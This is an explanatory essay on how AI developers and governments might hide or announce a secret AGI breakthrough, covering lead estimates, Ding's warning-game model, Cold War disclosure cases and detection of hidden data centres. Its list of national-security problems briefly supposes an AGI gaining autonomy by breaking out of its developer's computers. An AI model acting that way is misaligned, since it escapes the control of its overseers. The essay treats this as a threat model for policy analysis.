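# Secret breakthroughs in the race to AGI: how rival firms and governments would respond

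## What a secret breakthrough is and who would have to respond

A secret breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a large gain in capability that its developer knows about and its rivals do not. The breakthrough that has drawn the most attention is reaching, or nearly reaching, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI. They compete with one another, and so do their governments, especially those of the United States and China. If one developer got there first and kept it secret, everyone else would be making decisions based on a false picture of the race. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has done this yet, so researchers draw on game theory, the history of the atomic bomb and other secret technologies, wargames, and recently the events of 2026, when American companies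 withheld some of their strongest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress. If the follower's best model in December can do what the leader's best model could do in June, the lead is six months. Outsiders cannot measure a lead accurately because they do not see internal models, which a company has built and uses but has not released. An internal model may be well ahead of anything on sale.

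An AI company has two things worth stealing, its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training cheaper or models more capable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists protecting weights and protecting algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. They differ because weights are a very large file on a guarded computer, while an employee may be able to remember a method. A thief who learns the method can also use it to train later models, given enough chips, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

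### Three things a developer can hide

A developer can hide that a project exists, how far it has got, and how it works. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, tried to hide all three. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed that the project existed and had succeeded, so only its method was still secret. Five days later the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report, partly to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss.

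Officials disagreed about where to draw that line. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, thought the advanced technical details were the important secrets. Critics answered that even a general outline would save the Soviet Union time. The historian Michael Gordin sides mostly with the critics, because knowing which route had worked was useful even without the details. Soviet planners used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

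AI companies advertise their projects to investors, recruits and others. They mainly hide how far they have got and how their methods work, and they guard the methods more closely. The clearest recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

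How much a stolen method would help a rival depends on what kind of knowledge gives the leader its advantage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* distinguishes simple abstract ideas, which a spy can pass on easily, from engineering detail, which takes thousands of pages, and from tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiment to try, which a spy can hardly pass on at all. If progress comes mostly from making known kinds of models larger, there may be no single idea that a rival could steal to close the gap.

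### Why a rival's lead worries a state

Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. What would the government do? Mitre directs work on emerging risks at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, and the testimony set out five problems that AGI would raise:

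1. AGI might hand its first owner a "wonder weapon", such as an ability to find holes in an enemy's cyber defences so good that one surprise attack would settle the matter.
2. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, the balance of power might shift, because AGI could favour finding over hiding, say, or large numbers over precision.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and take non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
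4. An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor on the world stage itself, for example by breaking out of its developer's computers.
5. The race for AGI might bring on a period of instability in which the pursuit of superiority sets off a conflict instead of deterring one.

Secrecy matters much more for some of these problems than for others. A wonder weapon depends on it, because defenders who know of a new attack can start fixing the weaknesses it exploits. The balance of power shifts when whole armed forces adopt the technology, which is slow and hard to conceal. The malicious mentor and the runaway system would be dangerous whoever built them, although fewer people would be checking a secret project. Instability can arise without a breakthrough, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is ahead has the same reasons to act as one that is right.

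Some writers see a danger to the independence of states. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, may be able to use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. They would be more tempted to do so if they feared that an adversary would otherwise do it first. Companies make similar arguments. Anthropic contends that democracies have to lead in AI because the leaders will shape its rules, and that their present lead rests on computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may still be correct.

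### Whether a short lead can become a lasting one

The case for taking a lead of a few months seriously rests on AI that does AI research. Such a lead would hardly be worth a war if the follower could count on arriving a few months later. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a bipolar world with China holding the competitive advantage* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying, "A temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Bengio describes the mechanism. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and once the model exists, its owner can run many copies at once. If the model is as good as the best few researchers in a laboratory, the owner gains the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of such researchers. They build a better model, which is in turn a better researcher, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

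When AI speeds up AI research, the gap between two developers' models can widen while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and AI doubles a developer's pace once its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level in January and the follower in July. In those six months the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap between their models doubles. From July the follower also works at double pace, and by the next January it reaches the point where the leader was in July, still six months behind.

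So faster research widens the gap in capability but does not by itself change the gap in time. The lead becomes permanent only if something else happens. The leader might use its greater capability to hold the follower back, as Bengio fears, or to secure most of the world's chips. Or the follower might have kept up only by copying the leader's work, and then lose access to it.

There is now decent evidence that the speed-up has begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors. According to Lorica's summary of a METR study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from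 AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

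The size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A speedup of 1.1 times would be too small to matter much. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which many research tasks lack.

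A general speed-up also doesn't favour any one developer. Amodei says that the same thing is starting to happen across the industry, and if all the leaders accelerate together, none of them has to pull ahead. The public evidence so far is consistent with this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's closer to the top than at any time since February. This evidence covers only released models, so it would miss a secret breakthrough.

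In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges a later step in the argument. Bauschard asks which abilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks why the leading country would still control AI that was strong enough to make those things irrelevant. Nobody has fully answered the question about factories and logistics. The best partial answer is the cyber attack in Mitre's list, because software needs neither factories nor logistics. On present evidence, acceleration is real, but a permanent lead is a conjecture that governments may well act on.

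### How large the leads are in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models on the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December. All three companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so every published figure for a lead compares only released models.

The usual comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. By that method, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every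 day after that because the model did not change. Lags measured this way drop with each new release, so the date of measurement matters a good deal.

Other measures give different estimates. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Its later comparison of open and closed models put the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months, a difference in ability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged in the spring that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, but a percentage of a test score does not convert simply into months. *How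 far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions, probably partly because developers can train towards questions they have seen.

The size of the lead also depends on the skill being measured. US policymakers had taken comfort in a lead over China of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), until Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July and beat the top American models in one set of coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models to 28.5. In a second test, on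 known flaws in a web browser's code, the best American models managed the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Mantell and Stewart's October figure for the open-weight lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, about double Raschka's figure for the general lag. The cybersecurity lag matters more to a government worried about wonder weapons.

If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month lag in late 2026 represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before the speed-up. The present lag may also be a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders slowed down or stopped giving outsiders access to their models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's strength into a home-grown part (its own chips, talent and data) and a part derived from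 the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, so a secret breakthrough might open a wider gap than the public figures suggest.

### Who has to decide, and in what order

The developer knows about the advance first and makes the first choice, which is whether to hide it, announce it, or tell a select few. Those few may or may not include its home government. The US government owned its secret in 1945, but today, as Mitre pointed out to the senators, companies develop the technology and officials have to find out what they have. Relations between the two can be awkward. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had engineers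 working inside the National Security Agency while the Commerce Department was ordering it to cut foreigners off from its two newest models.

Rival firms have to guess how far ahead the developer is and decide whether to speed up, copy or carry on as before. Rival governments have to make the same guess with more at stake and cruder options, including theft, sabotage and, at the extreme, a preventive attack to stop a rival before it grows stronger. Mitre urged the US government to plan for China getting ahead by surprise. Most other states have no leading developer and depend on access to somebody else's models, but they can still act, as Britain did when it helped test Kimi K3.

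After the developer's choice, events run roughly in this order. Outsiders pick up signs of a breakthrough and estimate the developer's lead, accurately or not. Their uncertainty changes how fast everyone works and how much risk they accept. If the lead looks real, rivals try to catch up through their own work or theft, and some may consider sabotage or attack. Meanwhile, the home government decides how much control to take over the developer, up to nationalisation (state ownership). Rivals can also try to reassure one another, but this requires verification, a way to check that each party is keeping to an agreement. Events may not follow this order. A government could take over its developer before any rival notices anything, and a rival could attack over a breakthrough that never happened.

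## Why a developer hides an advance or announces it

A developer that has made a breakthrough can publish everything, say nothing, or reveal only part of it, such as what its model can do but not how it works. Any public statement reaches investors, regulators, rivals, thieves and the owners of vulnerable software at the same time, and the developer would like only some of them to act on it.

### What a company gains either way

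Hiding an advance protects a developer's lead. Even announcing a success without details can help rivals, because they learn that the problem is solvable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's early success always benefits its opponent for this reason. Choi assumed that firms cannot hide a success, but a firm that can hide one has good reason to.

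A longer lead can also give a developer time for safety work. Bostrom (2017), a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the controls for an advanced AI take six more months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still come first, but one with only a month's lead would have to skip it or lose the lead to someone less careful. Publishing code and methods shrinks everyone's lead, so Bostrom worries that this kind of openness could make the last stage of the race more dangerous, but he wants developers to share safety techniques.

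Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that leading AI companies present secrecy as a safeguard while it gives them a competitive advantage, and cites OpenAI's limited release of GPT-4 as an example. A company could keep quiet out of either caution or self-interest, so an outsider can rarely tell which motive is at work.

Keeping quiet may also keep governments away, since officials can hardly regulate or seize a model they do not know about. Bostrom thinks that openness about capabilities would make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. He thinks openness about code and science would make it less likely, because developers in many countries would have the technology, leaving less to seize. By that reasoning, a company afraid of nationalisation should publish its methods and hide its capabilities. The leading AI companies, however,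 mostly keep their methods secret while announcing what their models can do, so they probably worry more about customers and competitors than about seizure.

Secrecy gives thieves less reason to pick one company over another, which could protect an obscure laboratory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are obvious targets whatever they announce, so for them secrecy mainly keeps thieves from knowing which project to go after. But a company that tells only a few of its staff about a breakthrough gives up some innovation. *Secret Innovation* (2024) reports broad agreement among scholars that organisations innovate more when employees share ideas with colleagues.

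Announcing an advance attracts money and staff. A company that needs billions for chips has to show investors results. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom suspects this matters most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their own research with outside work. In 2017 these motives were strong enough that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show how far the balance has since shifted toward secrecy.

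A developer may hide an advance because the prize for winning is so large. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can make an intermediate discovery that speeds up the final innovation, and must then decide whether to disclose it. In the model, very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure, which slows innovation overall because other firms cannot build on the discovery. Few prizes have looked as large as AGI does to the companies pursuing it, so they will probably become more secretive as they think they are getting close.

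A company may also announce an advance to discourage a rival, or to warn people whose systems are at risk. Both can backfire.

### Why states show some weapons and hide others

A state cannot deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy has never heard of. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the standard example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but does not announce it in time. Disclosure would not have made that machine less effective, but many real military capabilities work less well once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. When a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans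 needed years to recover part of the ability.

An enemy has little reason to believe a state that merely claims to have a secret capability, and proving the claim may show the enemy what to fix. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, conclude that a state in peacetime is more likely to signal a secret capability when the capability could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

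Two Cold War cases from their earlier essay show the difference. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The Americans hid it because they had nothing else like it and the Soviets could have closed the gaps it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The release revealed an American listening capability, but that capability was useful rather than unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were too sluggish to overhaul their communications quickly.

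By these tests, a state with an AI model that finds security flaws has reason to hide each flaw, because an enemy that learns of a flaw can repair it. But if the model can find new flaws faster than the enemy repairs old ones, the state can give up a few to prove that the model works. It would then do best to reveal the model and conceal the rest of the flaws, at least until the enemy had a similar model and could look for them itself.

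Such partial disclosure has worked before. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and fed them false information about how stealth worked. Green and Long quote a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their 2020 article, the naval strategist Holmes (2020) objects that concealing and revealing were never strict alternatives, because a state can demonstrate that it can hit ships at a given range and still keep the missile's technical data secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026, when they announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet but named no algorithms.

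Holmes adds that extreme secrecy can make a weapon less useful, since people who never practise with it under realistic conditions will use it badly. Secrecy can also harm planning. The Pentagon restricts its most sensitive projects to short lists of people, and Green and Long report that even in classified wargames many players know only that these capabilities supposedly exist and work. One American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". If a government had a secret AI advance, its generals and diplomats could easily end up making plans without knowing about it. Officials may be slow to correct this. Swire argues in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society.

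### When a warning makes a rival speed up

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Software maintainers could use the warning to protect themselves, and competitors could see that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this situation as a game. A laboratory has proof of a hazard and decides whether to warn the public. A rival sees whether there is a warning and decides whether to accelerate its research or keep to its planned pace.

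The warning proves only that the hazard is real, not how good the laboratory's models are. The rival can still infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. Ding uses "advanced" to mean that the laboratory has passed a milestone that gives it a valuable lead the rival could still close. Proof of the hazard makes rushing look riskier to the rival, but the hint of progress also makes catching up look more valuable.

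The model uses these quantities:

- q is the probability that a laboratory with proof of a hazard is advanced, before anyone knows whether it will warn.
- u is the rival's threshold. Accelerating pays if the rival believes the laboratory is advanced with a probability above u.
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates, and K_L is what a less advanced one loses. K_H is larger, because the advanced laboratory has a lead to protect.
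- b is what the laboratory gains by warning. It includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory itself, plus any publicity or subsidy.
- k is the cost of preparing a warning, such as outside checks and removing details that attackers could use. It differs between laboratories and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.
- x is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

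A laboratory warns if b − k is greater than its expected loss, which is K_H × x for an advanced laboratory and K_L × x for any other. Because k is spread evenly between 0 and C, the share of advanced laboratories that warn is (b − K_H × x)/C, and the share of the others is (b − K_L × x)/C.

This example uses q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 4, K_L = 2, C = 10 and b = 3. A threshold of 0.4 would arise if, for example, chasing an advanced laboratory were worth 10 to the rival, chasing a less advanced one were worth nothing, and the money and added risk of rushing together came to 4.

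If the rival never accelerated after a warning, 30% of each kind of laboratory would warn, and 60% of the warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above the threshold, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated after a warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 4 by warning and gain at most 3, so it would keep silent. Only less advanced laboratories would still warn, so the rival would have no advanced laboratory to catch up with.

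The stable outcome lies in between, where the rival is exactly indifferent and accelerates some of the time. When q is above u, Ding finds that

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here b† is the gain from warning at which the rival would always accelerate, and x stays at 1 for any larger b. If q is no higher than u, the rival never accelerates, because even if advanced laboratories were as likely to warn as others, too few warnings would come from them to justify accelerating.

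With these numbers, b† = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6, so x = 3/5.6, or about 0.54. Out of 1,000 laboratories with proof of a hazard, 600 are advanced, and 51 of those (about 9%) warn, as do 77 of the other 400 (about 19%). Advanced laboratories therefore give 51 of the 128 warnings, or 40%, which is exactly the rival's threshold.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. A laboratory whose warning would cost 1.5 to prepare will publish it if less advanced but stay silent if advanced, though the proof is equally good in both cases. A sensible rival therefore believes the warning completely but treats it as weaker evidence of progress. Anyone judging the race from public warnings should do the same, and should remember that the most worrying findings may go unpublished.

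#### Why paying for warnings can backfire

Suppose a government wants more warnings and offers a reward that raises b from 3 to 4.5. Reporting rises by half, to about 13% of advanced laboratories and 29% of the others. The probability that the rival accelerates after each warning also rises by half, to 0.80, but the rival's belief after a warning stays at 0.4. The reward encourages more advanced laboratories to report, which would push that belief above the threshold. The rival then accelerates more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories from reporting to bring the belief back down to 0.4.

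With the subsidy, more than twice as many warnings would be followed by acceleration, because there would be 1.5 times as many warnings and each would be 1.5 times as likely to provoke the rival. An official who checked the published warnings might still conclude that the subsidy had done no harm, because they would be just as accurate as before and come from the same mix of laboratories. The belief stays exactly constant only when there is one rival with one threshold. When Ding allows rivals to have different costs, the belief rises with the reward, but less than it would if rivals did not react.

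The extra warnings make the world safer only if the repairs they prompt reduce the risk of an accident by more than rivals' rushing adds. In Ding's illustration, the repairs that follow a warning cut the probability of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's rush adds 4. Using those figures with b = 3, the rush adds 2.1 points on average, so warnings reduce the risk overall. With b = 4.5, it adds 3.2 points on average, so warnings slightly increase the risk.

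This cannot happen if the laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too. It would share both the harm from the rival's rush and the benefit from the repairs, so it would warn only when the benefit was greater. Subsidies and publicity give it other reasons to warn, so it may do so even when the harm is greater. Ding still finds a case for a moderate subsidy when laboratories have little to lose in an accident and so warn too seldom. Compulsory disclosure would not avoid the problem either. If every laboratory with proof had to publish it, 60% of the reports in the example would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would accelerate after every report.

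*Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that each receive private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. It finds that policies promoting disclosure across the board may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

#### What a confidential channel changes

Ding's remedy is to let laboratories also report to defenders in private. In the example with b = 3, suppose a private report is worth 2.6 to the laboratory, 0.4 less than a public warning, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will then go public only if its expected loss from provoking the rival is at most 0.4. Since it loses 4 if the rival accelerates, the probability of provoking the rival can be at most one in ten.

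The rival accelerates after one public warning in ten, compared with more than half without the private channel. If it accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report in private, and the remaining public warnings would not be worth reacting to. The share of laboratories that report rises to 26% among advanced laboratories and 28% among the others. A little under half of the advanced laboratories that report do so in public, as do all of the others that report. In Ding's own example, the private channel cuts the rate of acceleration from 61% to 8% and makes the safety gain from warnings more than six times as large.

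All of this assumes that the rival never learns about the confidential reports. But widely used software has many defenders, and some of them work for rival AI companies, so in practice the reports would sometimes leak. It is unclear how much of the benefit would survive. Sharing the reports with few enough defenders to keep them secret would probably also protect fewer systems.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies respond to news of one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is less clear whether Anthropic's Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools a week later, but the programme had been running since February, and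 Ding accepts that the announcement's effect cannot be determined from public records. Anthropic had also published test results along with the warning, so competitors did not have to rely on inference.

### When an announcement makes a rival give up

The conclusions of Ding's model depend on the rival being able to catch up. If the advanced laboratory's lead were insurmountable, the rival would gain less from chasing it than from chasing a less advanced one, and news of its progress would discourage the rival. Advanced laboratories would then have more reason than others to announce their progress, and their silence would no longer be the concern.

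Economists who study patent races have focused mostly on this kind of deterrence. Ding contrasts the model with two papers from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang look at milestones that encourage a rival by showing that a goal is feasible, but also discourage it by showing that the leader is further ahead. In their account, firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

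*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an earlier version of the first paper, shows how the deterrence works. In its model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and neither can see the other's progress. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without revealing the method, much as Samsung did by publishing a video of its folding phone. After seeing the proof, a rival still looking for its first breakthrough gets discouraged and works less, while one that has already made it learns that the two firms are level and works harder.

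The firm that reveals an advance also puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rival learns how far it has got and will never disclose its own progress in return. Kocourek finds that revealing at once is worthwhile only when research is hard, since the rival is likely to be stuck at the first stage for a long time. When research is easy, both firms keep quiet and each expects the other to catch up soon. When research is moderately hard, each firm would like the other to reveal first, so both wait. Whatever the difficulty, firms do better when they can choose whether to reveal than when rules forbid or require it.

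Data on drug development fit the idea that the effect of an announcement depends on who makes it. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) used records of clinical trials to study how pharmaceutical companies responded to one another. Companies invested less in research after a strong rival registered the start of a trial, and more after a weak rival did. The deterrent effect was stronger in areas of medicine where trials usually succeed, presumably because a trial there is more likely to lead to a product.

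Patents give firms another reason to publish. *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) starts from the puzzle that research firms reveal a surprising amount. One explanation is that nobody can patent what is already public, so a firm can publish to block or delay a competitor's patent. This has little bearing on AGI, because nobody will win that race by filing a patent, and publishing a method would give it to everyone.

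For the leading AI companies in late 2026, Ding's assumption looks more realistic than an insurmountable lead. Their released models are similar in capability, and open-weight models are not far behind. Second place is also worth far more than in a patent race, where the loser may get nothing. OpenAI can sell a great deal of AI without having the best model. An announcement might deter a small company that was already thinking of leaving the race, but it seems much less likely to persuade Google or China to stop. If recursive self-improvement made a lead permanent, it would be more plausible that an announcement would deter companies, but a government that believed it was about to lose for good might take more drastic action than cutting its research budget.

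### What the models leave out

The rival in these models can only work faster or slower. It cannot steal the method, sabotage the leader's laboratory, ask its government for help or copy a released model by distillation. The models also leave out the leader's own government, so the fear of seizure that Bostrom describes doesn't affect the leader's decision. Adding either government could change whether the leader hides its advance or announces it. A laboratory might stay silent because a warning would draw official attention, or speak because it would rather meet officials early and on good terms.

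Ding also assumes that a laboratory knows whether it has a lead that its rival could still close. Real developers cannot see one another's internal models, so a company might keep quiet to protect a lead it does not have, or issue a warning from which an equally advanced competitor learns only that the two are level. Kocourek's model includes this uncertainty, so a firm in it can accidentally spur on a rival it hoped to discourage.

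Both models assume that a company can prove its claims. A company that issues a warning has to convince people who suspect it of advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, described the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing". Companies also face the decision repeatedly, and a model in which the laboratory decides once leaves out the later consequences. A company that exaggerates one danger may find that nobody patches anything after its next warning, and a company that hides one may lose its government's trust for years.

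Nobody has measured K_H, u or any of the other quantities for a real AI company. The formulas can show the direction of an incentive, but a figure such as 54% applies only to the example. The formulas also assume that no information leaks from a laboratory that stays silent, but OpenAI learnt about the outside work on Navier–Stokes from rumours.

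## How outsiders find out, and how they get it wrong

A developer that keeps a breakthrough secret still has to buy chips and electricity, put up buildings and employ people, and any of these can reveal the breakthrough. Outsiders want to know whether a developer is carrying out a large training run and whether it has found a new method, but few signals help answer both questions.

| Signal | A large training run? | A new method? |
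|---|---|---|
| Chip and power purchases | Only that the buyer could carry one out | No |
| Building sites | Only that the owner could carry one out | No |
| Electricity use at a working site | Often | No |
| Hiring | Weak evidence at best | Sometimes the subject, rarely the method |
| A sudden end to publication | No | That there may be one, but not what it is |
| Leaks | Yes, if the source knows | Yes, if the source understands it |
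| Rumours | Unreliably | Unreliably, and usually without the details |
| Unexplained results | No | No, only that some model has improved |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Very large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A data centre with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply it are visible even in public satellite images.

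*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on public satellite images, a program for spotting data centres caught every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below it. This was only a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

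Sales records reveal who owns chips more often than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. They think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could in theory be that large, though there is no sign that anyone has gathered the missing chips in one place.

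A government could go further and hide a data center underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a working seabed site with 100,000 H100s might escape notice completely. Building the site would be much harder to hide, and so would maintaining it, because large training runs still need a lot of hands-on repair. A data center in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and its construction could pass for mining.

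Once outsiders know about a site, its electricity use can show whether a training run is under way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested ways to disguise training runs. The best one escaped detection after a day in only about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. But outsiders need power readings to detect a run this way, and a hostile government is unlikely to supply them.

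### People and results

People are the most promising source on new methods. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to progress at the frontier, so an intelligence agency could plausibly notice when well-known ones change jobs or disappear from public view. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. Agencies can also look for unusual hiring and chip rentals. These methods will probably become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know what a laboratory has found.

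Outsiders can test a released model. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without any involvement from the Chinese companies that made them. But it can study an internal model only if the developer grants access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the public needs more evidence about internal development, including how much AI is speeding up a company's progress. Anthropic redacted much of that evidence from METR's October study.

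Companies do disclose some details of their internal models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had held it back. It might have been too specialised, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, so the company could already have had a better model by the time outsiders read it.

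### Whether a large project can stay hidden

As part of a wider case against racing, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national project to build superintelligence would be "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret". They expect that China could tell the United States was close to superintelligence from its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller.

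The argument is strongest if progress depends mainly on computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used in training. If they are right, a developer can hardly get far ahead without many more chips, which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

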